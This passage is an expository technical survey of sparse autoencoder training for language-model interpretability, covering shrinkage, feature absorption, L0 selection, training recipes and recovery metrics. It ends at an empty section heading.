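The dictionary's limited size restricts how many pairs of features can have their own latent. A wider model with 100,000 features has about 5 billion pairs, and a latent assigned to a rare pair is not available for anything else. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that composite latents are therefore most likely for features that often occur together. It also makes the broader criticism that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly connected to the observed network. The sparsity term expresses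 an assumption researchers have made about the features.

There is some evidence of composite latents in language models. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first. The second autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the latent's direction can be decomposed further, but not that the decomposition is right, because the observed network may well have a feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those of related features.

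### Shrinkage

Even a latent with exactly the right direction reports the wrong strength under an L1 penalty. Take one active feature with value a. The loss is

(a − z)² + λz

Its slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = a − λ/2

If a feature's value a is below λ/2, the best code for it is zero. With λ = 0.2, a feature of value 1 is coded as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 is coded as zero. Coding 1 as 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the total loss is lower.

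The loss of 0.1 is the same for every strength, so it distorts weak activations the most. A feature of value 5 loses 2% of its strength, but one of value 0.3 loses a third. The amount lost also depends on how the directions of active features overlap. In the triangle, when two features are active at value 1, their directions partly cancel, so lowering both latents together adds less reconstruction error. Each feature then loses λ instead of λ/2, and its value falls from 1 to 0.8.

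Raising λ to get fewer active latents makes the shrinkage worse, because a single number controls both. One response is to change what the penalty measures. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a penalty on a norm is smallest when every latent is zero, and links this pressure to latents that stop firing altogether. It replaces the norm with a measure called Hoyer density, which depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm (the ordinary length). The follow-up *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) gives this form for one latent's values z on a batch of B inputs, leaving out a trainable offset:

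density = (‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√B − 1)

The density is 0 if the latent fires on a single input and 1 if it fires equally on all of them. Multiplying all the latent's values by the same number doesn't change its density, so there is no reward for making them small. The density measures how selectively one latent fires over many inputs, whereas L0 counts how many latents fire on one input.

### Limits on the number of active latents

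Most newer designs control L0 more directly. In the simplest, TopK, the encoder computes all m values, keeps the K largest, and sets the others to zero. (The researcher chooses K, while k is the number of features that are actually active.) The loss has no L1 term to pull the surviving values down, so a feature of value 1 can be coded as 1.

TopK keeps the same number of latents for every input, although a token in a dense legal sentence may involve more features than a comma. BatchTopK relaxes this by pooling the latent values from a batch of B inputs and keeping the B × K largest, so K is the average number per input and can be a fraction. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the comparison within the batch.

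JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold τ. A value above τ passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. Because the output jumps at the threshold, training needs an artificial slope there to adjust τ. It also needs a sparsity penalty, because JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses the penalty tanh(4z), where z is the latent's value multiplied by the length of its direction. The penalty is 0.38 at z = 0.1 and 0.9993 at z = 1. It hardly grows beyond that, so it acts almost like a count of active latents and lets strong latents keep their values.

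Gated encoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one calculation to determine whether a latent is on and another to determine its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes an already trained autoencoder with an adjustable activation function. Its sparsity penalty is the squared relative distance between the current L0 and a target. In its experiments, an ordinary L1 penalty gave only the combinations of sparsity and reconstruction error that the original autoencoder already offered, whatever the penalty's weight λ.

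All these designs reduce or remove shrinkage, but they still favor composite latents. In the triangle example with K = 1, when features 1 and 2 are both active, the true dictionary can use only one of them, so its squared error is at least 0.75. A pair latent reproduces the same input exactly. Composite latents therefore keep their advantage, which now comes from lower reconstruction error instead of a lower penalty.

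A cap can also be too loose to prevent copying, because copying never needs more than n active latents. In the triangle example, K = 2 lets the four copying latents reconstruct every input perfectly, so the constraint has no effect on the choice of dictionary. The constraint affects that choice only when K is well below n.

### Absorption

Composite latents for unrelated features require extra latents in the dictionary, but two features can be merged without any if one implies the other. For example, the feature "short" implies the feature "starts with S", because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child.

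Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and both values are 1. If the two features are coded separately, the word "short" activates two latents and the L1 penalty is 2. Alternatively, the child's latent can take the merged direction, which is the sum of the two directions divided by √2 to give it length one. It then reproduces the whole activation vector at a value of 1.414, and the parent's latent stays at zero. On other words that start with S, the parent's latent works as before. Both versions have the same number of latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged version, which is called absorption, has a lower L1 penalty.

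| Input | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone ("snake") | parent 1; cost 1 | parent 1; cost 1 |
| Parent and child ("short") | parent 1, child 1; cost 2 | merged child 1.414; cost 1.414 |

The encoder can do this in one pass by computing the parent's latent from the input's dot product with the parent direction minus the child direction, which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The parent's decoder direction is still correct, so someone who inspects only the dictionary may not notice the problem.

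Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss, but they let the merged direction grow longer than one, which reduces the penalty on the second input from 2 to 1. If the length is fixed at one, the reduction is smaller, but absorption still lowers the loss. When the child's latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.414 at δ = 1, so training can move all the way to absorption without the penalty ever rising.

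An experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents confirmed that absorption occurs. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. In a second test, feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs, and feature 1 fired on 5%, only when feature 0 did. The autoencoder merged feature 0 into the latent for feature 1, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing when both features were present. With unit-length directions, absorption reduces the average sparsity penalty for these two features by about 10%, from 0.30 to 0.271.

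Partial absorption can occur even when the child feature sometimes fires without its parent. In another run, the child (feature 1) fired with the parent (feature 0) in 95% of cases and alone in the other 5%. The parent's latent was 1.00 when the parent fired alone and 0.67 when the child was also present. Varying the parent's strength also led to partial absorption, because a merged latent cannot adjust the two features separately. When both features had the value 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 to make up the difference, but it did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In both cases, the latent would be an inaccurate measure of the parent.

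Replacing the L1 penalty with a cap on the number of active latents does not necessarily prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 features with K = 2, because each merger lets another latent be active. The stated probabilities imply that 2.14 features were active on average, slightly more than K allowed. The experiment therefore does not show whether absorption would have appeared if K had been large enough for every active feature.

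### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real activations, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of each token, a property they could always check. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

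One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of relevant cases on which it fires), was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though both the probe and the language model could identify the word's first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's similarity to the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

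Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the language model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent before zeroing it, the effect largely disappeared. The language model was therefore using information about the letter from the "short" latent.

They then measured how often this happens among the tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Their absorption rate is the fraction of these tokens on which every main latent for the letter is inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones and their own L1 and TopK autoencoders for other small models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0.

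These rates are probably underestimates. The measure misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction, or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token. However, all the evidence comes from spelling, a task with a built-in strict hierarchy of general and specific features, so it is less certain how common absorption is among features of meaning.

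SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (Karvonen et al., 2025), includes an absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains it with an example: if the main latent should have fired on ten words but other latents cover three of them, the score is 30%. The paper also reports high scores at low L0, consistent with the earlier result.

Several proposed remedies for absorption change the training objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty being computed separately for each input. One latent can represent "starts with S" on "snake" while another represents it on "short", with no penalty for the inconsistency. The paper adds a term that compares latents across a batch, and reports less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts token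 co-occurrence patterns during training, and reports lower absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* mentions the more restrictive option of using the same vector for a latent's encoder and decoder. The parent's latent then cannot keep the correct direction in the dictionary while its encoder is altered to stop it activating on "short". The restriction may worsen reconstruction, and it also rules out using different encoder and decoder vectors, which can help cancel interference.

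### How many latents should be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the right L0 for an autoencoder is the average number of active features, and that an autoencoder with a different L0 learns wrong directions. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, which seems to leave the choice of L0 up to them.

Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active with probability 0.4, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with K = 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then started another autoencoder from this correct solution and trained it with K = 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of feature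 0. This component was negative when feature 0 tended to be absent while the others were present. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

A small example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows how reducing reconstruction error can favor latents that mix features. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent can be active on each input. A latent with the pure direction of feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. A latent that mixes the two features in the ratio 3 to 2 is slightly wrong on every input where a feature is active, but its average error is only 0.154. Two latents can remove the error entirely if one represents feature 1 and the other an equal mix of both features. This solution is absorption, since feature 2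 never occurs without feature 1 in this example.

They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than K active features. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular and that the autoencoder has no biases and uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder. In that setting, reducing the error always pushes the dictionary toward positive mixtures of features, even features that seldom occur together. The proof therefore explains mixing in general, but not the negative mixtures in the experiments or the absence of mixing between uncorrelated features.

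A larger experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder recovered the features at K = 11. At K = 18 many latents were still correct, but at K = 5 every latent was affected. Lowering K to 11 from a higher value during training also worked, but an autoencoder that started at K = 2 did not fully recover when K rose to 11.

At K = 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions and limited to the same five latents had an error of 4.88. The usual plot of error against L0 would therefore make the wrong dictionary look better. This can happen whenever L0 is below the true value, which nobody knows for a language model.

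Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average overlap between the dictionary's directions as a guide to choosing L0. They measure overlap as the absolute cosine of the angle between each pair of directions. When many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions overlap. In the experiment with 50 features, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. They also trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents at a time, tested on more than 100 tasks, performed best at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate a suitable L0 of 200 to 250. Most of the published autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

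The evidence is weaker for language models than for the artificial data. Good classification does not prove that the directions are correct, and the overlap curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range, so it rules out very low values better than it identifies the best one. Related features may also have similar directions in the observed network, so the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests.

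Their estimate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier first-letter results, where single latents in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B classified letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50, and those in later layers at about 50 to 100. At lower L0 the latents missed more cases, and at higher L0 they had more false positives. The two studies used different autoencoders and tasks, and the best L0 in the first-letter study varied by letter. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents fired too often while others had become cleaner. They suspect that JumpReLU works better at high L0 because each latent has its own threshold. On the artificial data, JumpReLU autoencoders also settled near the true L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths.

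Other ways of setting L0 also have problems. Bricken and colleagues looked for the dictionary that minimized the total information needed to describe the latents and the remaining error, but this total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with hundreds of active latents had lower totals than sparser runs. Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method based on description length. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it cannot be used to choose L0 at a given width, because it compares only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. Lee and colleagues (2025) let L0 vary by input, adding latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation vector. Their method assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, and it tends to give a much higher L0 than most researchers use.

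According to *HiPACE* (2026), the SAEBench results favour a moderate L0, and Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes, score best. A benchmark on a real language model can show which L0 scores best, but it has no true L0 for comparison. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides one by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average.

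## Training the autoencoder step by step

Bricken and colleagues (2023) described their training procedure in enough detail to serve as a worked example. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses several of the same steps to train a public collection of autoencoders on Google's Gemma 3 language models.

### Choosing a site and collecting activations

A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer. Researchers can train an autoencoder on activations from any of these places. Bricken and colleagues chose the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model, after the ReLU, because nobody can understand such a model without decomposing those neurons' activations. The results were also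 easier to check because, with no later layers, each latent's direction has an almost linear effect on the model's output.

McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer. They then replaced the activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. Replacing the residual stream consistently worsened predictions the most, although the autoencoders left a similar share of the variance unexplained at all three sites. A likely reason is that later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas an MLP or attention output is only one contribution to it.

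Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept the activation vectors for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch mixed many passages. Neighboring tokens tend to share a topic, and taking too many from one passage seemed to increase the number of dead latents. They also avoided reusing vectors. Training ran for 1 million steps of 8,192 vectors each, or just over 8 billion in total.

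*Towards Monosemanticity* reports that training on more data made the latents subjectively sharper and easier to interpret. One reason to expect this is that a larger sample contains more examples of rare features. A feature that fires on one token in 10 million appears about 800 times in 8 billion tokens, but probably not at all in 5 million.

### Scaling and starting values

The typical length of an activation vector can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a penalty weight λ is hard to reuse. If the activations are ten times larger, the squared error is a hundred times larger, while an L1 penalty grows only tenfold and a count of active latents does not grow at all. McDougall and colleagues therefore multiply all vectors from a site by one fixed number, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1. After training, they adjust the autoencoder's weights so that it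 works on the original activations.

Comparisons of λ between papers also depend on how each paper writes its loss. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 neurons but sum the L1 penalty over the latents, so their λ is equivalent to a λ 512 times larger in a loss that sums the squared error too.

The encoder subtracts the constant b before it computes the latents, and the decoder adds it back:

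z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is the encoder's weight matrix and c holds one bias per latent. On toy problems whose data had an offset, Bricken and colleagues did not get the expected results until they subtracted b from the input. They initialized b to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. McDougall and colleagues initialized b to zero.

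In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most, the encoder and decoder each had 512 × 4,096 weights, for a total of about 4.2 million parameters including biases. Their largest autoencoder, with 131,072 latents, had about 134 million. They initialized the weights randomly. McDougall and colleagues start with random decoder directions, scale them to length one, and copy them into the encoder, so each latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction.

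After that, training can move a latent's encoder and decoder vectors apart. Bricken and colleagues saw why this helps when they examined three latents for different kinds of base64 strings, which are binary data written as text. The latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder vectors were further apart, which made each latent less likely to activate on the wrong kind of string. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

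### One training step

At each step, the autoencoder computes the latents and the reconstruction for a batch of activation vectors, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. We can work through this calculation with the three features in two neurons. Suppose the encoder is tied, meaning that it uses the dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ as its weights. Let b be zero, every encoder bias be −0.1, and λ be 0.2.

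| | Feature 1 active | Features 1 and 2 active |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (1, 0) | (1/2, 0.866) |
| Inner products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| After adding the bias | 0.9, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, −1.1 |
| Latents after the ReLU | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (0.9, 0) | (0.2, 0.346) |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| L1 penalty | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Loss | 0.19 | 0.52 |

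Both recipes use Adam, an optimizer that sets the step size for each weight from running averages of its past gradients. Bricken and colleagues found that lower learning rates gave a lower loss and more latents that seemed real, if training ran long enough. McDougall and colleagues gradually raise the learning rate to 7 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 1,000 steps. They also raise the sparsity penalty from zero to its full weight over the first 50,000 steps, which presumably lets training move the latents toward useful directions before the penalty switches many of them off.

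Bricken and colleagues first kept the dictionary directions at length one by rescaling each direction after every step. However, Adam's running averages still included changes in length that the rescaling had undone. They then removed the part of the gradient that points along each direction before passing the gradient to Adam, which gave a small but real reduction in loss. McDougall and colleagues remove this part too, and also rescale the directions after every update.

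### Reviving dead latents

A latent that stays at zero on every input receives no gradient through its ReLU, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues saw more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small or training ran too long. They resampled the dead latents, which means giving them new weights based on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly:

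1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they listed every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. They computed the loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss.
3. They scaled this input to length one and made it the latent's new dictionary direction.
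4. They pointed the latent's encoder vector the same way, at 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set its bias to zero.
5. They reset Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

Because its encoder vector is short, the revived latent fires only weakly at first and has little effect on the others. This procedure worked better than leaving the dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if the researchers resampled too often. TopK autoencoders often use an auxiliary loss instead, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. This gives the dead latents a gradient again.

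### Diagnosing failures during training

No single number is enough to tell whether training is going well, so researchers watch L0 together with the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues divide this error by the error of always guessing the average activation vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Researchers also measure how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstructions replace the activations.

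The firing-frequency histogram shows how often individual latents fire. It counts how many latents fire on a given share of tokens, with the shares on a logarithmic scale. Dead latents never fire in the sample. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reported 11% dead latents on GPT-2 for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with periodic resampling and an L0 of about 36. An autoencoder with an extra layer in its encoder reconstructed slightly better with fewer active latents, but 22% of its latents were dead.

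Counting the latents that never fire misses those that fire very rarely. Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of how often latents fired, and many had two peaks. In one example, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group seemed interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group did. Bricken and colleagues consider the rarer group an artifact of training, and more of its latents died when training ran longer. In Nanda's replication no latents were dead, but more than half belonged to a group that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder vectors in this group were almost all the same, and on one input 95% of the group fired together.

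Latents that are nearly always on appear at the other end of the histogram. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found an example in autoencoders they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the ReLU and JumpReLU versions, the most frequently active latent had a direction close to the negative of b. Such a latent mostly cancels the constant the decoder adds, and its activity provides little information about which digit is in the image.

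McDougall and colleagues add a penalty for latents that fire often. An aggressive version removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This may also suppress real features, because a property as broad as "English prose" could easily be present on more than 10% of tokens.

If the error is low but L0 is high, the autoencoder may simply be copying the activations. Detecting this requires comparing L0 with n. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports L0 values from about 880 to 1,400 for ReLU autoencoders with about 64,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. That model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the higher values are more than half its width.

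### Changes to the recipe since 2023

McDougall and colleagues use a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU and L1 penalty, with every latent's threshold starting at 0.001. Their sparsity penalty includes a target T for the number of active latents:

λ · (2/T) · (L0 − T)²

With T = 100, the penalty is 2λ when 110 latents are active and 50λ when 150 are. Unlike an L1 penalty, it also discourages having too few active latents. The targets in the collection range from 10 to 150, all below the L0 of 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, although that is an older model.

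The collection also uses Matryoshka training, in which the first latents in the dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the rest. Google DeepMind, which developed the collection, claims on its *Gemma Scope* page that this helps the autoencoders detect more useful concepts.

For some autoencoders, McDougall and colleagues add a short final stage that also takes the language model's predictions into account. They run the model once with its original activations and once with the reconstructions, and measure the difference between its two next-token distributions with the KL divergence. The loss is then

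(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE/KL

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β is a chosen weight. The factor α puts the two terms on the same scale, so β = 1 gives them equal weight. α is held constant when gradients are computed. This stage is meant to favor latents that affect the model's predictions over those that only help reproduce its activations.

They also fine-tune existing autoencoders for the chat versions of the models instead of training new ones, using public collections of user prompts and responses that the corresponding Gemma models generate.

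Much of the added computation goes into training more autoencoders. For each layer, McDougall and colleagues provide twelve autoencoders, one for each combination of three sites, two widths (about 16,000 and 256,000 latents) and two L0 targets. They also train wider autoencoders, with up to about 1 million latents, on the residual stream at four depths in each model. Bricken and colleagues had earlier considered an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron on a layer of 10,000 neurons, which is also 1 million latents. It would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought that training it might take more computation than training the language model.

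The amount of data per autoencoder has not grown in the same way. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on 8 billion tokens, about as many as Bricken and colleagues used. Far less may be enough for some purposes. One series in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests how well the single best latent identifies a given property of the text. The score is 0.756 after 5 million randomly chosen tokens, 0.797 after 50 million and 0.805 after 500 million. These properties are probably common, so the result does not show that 50 million tokens are enough to find rare features.

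### Limits of a one-pass encoder

In the worked forward pass, the dictionary is exactly right, but the encoder's latent values are much closer to optimal when feature 1 is active alone than when features 1 and 2 are both active. At λ = 0.2, when feature 1 is active alone, the best value for its latent is 0.9. When both features are active, the best values are 0.8 and 0.8, for a loss of 0.36. The encoder instead gives 0.4 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.52.

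The difference of 0.16 is an example of what O'Neill and colleagues call the amortisation gap. An encoder amortises the work of finding latent values by learning one quick rule during training, instead of solving a new problem for every input. Here no single bias suits both inputs. Raising it from −0.1 to 0.3 gives the pair its correct values of 0.8 and 0.8, but the encoder then outputs 1.3 for feature 1 alone, and the loss on that input rises from 0.19 to 0.35.

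Changing the encoder vectors cannot solve the problem either. If we ignore the L1 penalty, latent 1 should equal 1 whenever feature 1 has the value 1. Adding feature 2 or feature 3 must then leave the latent unchanged, so the latent's encoder vector has to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with a zero encoder vector has the same value on every input.

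O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version of this. If at least two features can be active at once, an encoder needs N independent linear readouts to recover every sparse combination exactly. The layer supplies only n numbers, so exact recovery is impossible when N is larger than n. This holds even when the directions satisfy the conditions of compressed sensing, under which an iterative algorithm succeeds.

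The theorem covers the worst case and requires exact recovery. It does not give the average size of the gap in a language model. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary identifies the active features with high probability on random inputs. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit for on-or-off features with Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum gives, for every activation vector, the exact probability that the feature is on.

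Several passes can remove nearly all the error in the small example. Costa and colleagues build an autoencoder around matching pursuit, a simpler version of orthogonal matching pursuit that doesn't solve for the selected strengths together and so may select the same latent more than once. When features 1 and 2 are active, their latents are tied at 1/2. Suppose the algorithm takes feature 1 at 0.5. The remainder is (0, 0.866), and feature 2 then gets 0.75. The next two steps add 0.375 to feature 1 and 0.1875 to feature 2, giving 0.875 and 0.9375. After these four steps the squared error has fallen from 1 to about 0.012, and further steps bring both values closer to 1.

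On MNIST, this autoencoder reconstructed images better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level that Costa and colleagues tested. It used half as many parameters because it needs no separate encoder. When the researchers fixed the number of selections at 10 and widened the dictionary, its reconstructions kept improving while those of the other designs leveled off. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more than those in the other designs, but the directions it selected for any single image overlapped less. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), applies the method to features arranged in a hierarchy, where it is meant to limit interference between levels while allowing similar directions within a level.

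Iterative encoding is slow, however. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a trained encoder processes about 1.8 million tokens a second on one graphics processor, while orthogonal matching pursuit processes 13,000. At those speeds, encoding 8 billion tokens would take about 75 minutes with the trained encoder and a week with matching pursuit.

### Whether a stronger encoder is better

Bricken and colleagues preferred one pass to an iterative algorithm because it is faster and because an iterative algorithm might recover features that the network cannot read. They argue that the network is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem, but that a sparse autoencoder, with nearly the same architecture as an MLP block, should be about as good as the network at reading features.

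O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a language model builds its activations through many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Their argument, like Vompa's about later layers, is about what the architecture permits and doesn't show what a trained model uses. Changing the strength of a recovered feature and observing the model's output tests this more directly than comparing architectures.

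In their experiments on artificial data, the stronger methods did better. With 16 features, 8 neurons and 3 active features, iterative sparse coding produced latents whose correlation with the true feature values was more than 10% higher than the ordinary autoencoder's. On GPT-2, they scored latents by how well a written explanation predicted when each one would fire. The median score was about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and the iterative method, and 0.83 for the autoencoder with an extra encoder layer. They suspect they tuned the iterative method poorly, and they cannot fully explain the 0.83 score. That score is evidence that a stronger encoder need not make latents harder to interpret, but it does not answer Bricken and colleagues' objection, since an interpretable latent may still represent something that the network cannot use.

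A better encoder is of limited use if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on combinations of known features that had not occurred together in training. An iterative encoding algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but it fell short with the autoencoder's dictionary because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. Alternating between iterative encoding and dictionary updates produced better dictionaries in small problems but failed when there were many features.

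*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* studies dictionaries that save storage by letting each direction involve only a few neurons. In the smallest version, each direction involved seven neurons, and replacing the trained encoder with matching pursuit recovered most of the prediction quality lost with the smaller dictionary. This result is compatible with that of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, though it seems to conflict with it, because a stronger encoder can reconstruct activations well even with wrong directions. The expander experiment measured how well the reconstruction preserved the language model's predictions, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether the latents matched true features.

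Encoding and dictionary learning also affect each other during training, because the latent values determine how each direction changes. Vafaii and colleagues redesign both in BeFOND, a method with no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on, taking into account what the overlapping latents already explain. Ordinary gradient steps change the directions of rare features slowly, and BeFOND corrects for this. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 latents matched the original Gemma Scope autoencoders at detecting named properties after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the originals.

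The comparison counts tokens rather than computation, and the new method needs many updates per token. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that ordinary autoencoders also approach their final detection scores after a small fraction of the usual data, so the new method may not account for all of the thousandfold reduction in tokens. But its scores kept rising as Vafaii and colleagues widened the dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while those of the one-pass designs largely leveled off. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that other iterative methods have had mixed results on language models.

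## Testing recovery where the true features are known

The true feature directions of a language model are unknown, so researchers cannot compare an autoencoder's dictionary with them and instead compute scores such as reconstruction error and detection accuracy. To make that comparison, researchers choose N directions themselves, generate activation vectors from them, train an autoencoder on the vectors alone, and check whether its dictionary contains the chosen directions.

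Some researchers draw the feature directions at random. Others compress known features with a toy model like the one Elhage and colleagues trained, which learns the directions during training. A reader commenting on Conjecture's 2022 experiment thought the toy model would be more realistic. One of the researchers replied that random directions in 256 dimensions are spread out about as well as those a toy model learns.

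### Matching directions to latents

An autoencoder can learn the right directions in any order, so a recovery score first has to pair each true direction with a latent. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, the Conjecture researchers, used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, vⱼ)

The score is the highest cosine similarity between each true direction dᵢ and any dictionary direction vⱼ, averaged over the N features. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true direction.

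The threshold for a good score depends on the number of neurons. In the triangle of three features in two neurons, the copying dictionary, which contains only the neurons' own axes, scores 0.91, because every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of the four half-axes. In 256 dimensions, a copying dictionary scores only about 0.2 against random directions.

MMCS also ignores every latent that is not the best match for some feature. If we take the triangle's true dictionary and add a latent for each pair of features, the score stays at 1, even though the added latents match no feature and may fire in place of those that do. Some researchers instead count the features whose best match has a cosine similarity above a fixed threshold, often 0.9, which still allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between the feature and the latent.

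Both scores use only the dictionary directions and ignore the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. A more complete test measures how often the matched latent fires on inputs where one known feature is active. Researchers can then set that latent to zero (ablation), or force it on when the feature is absent (steering), and measure whether the output for this feature changes more than the outputs for other features.

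### The 2022 experiment

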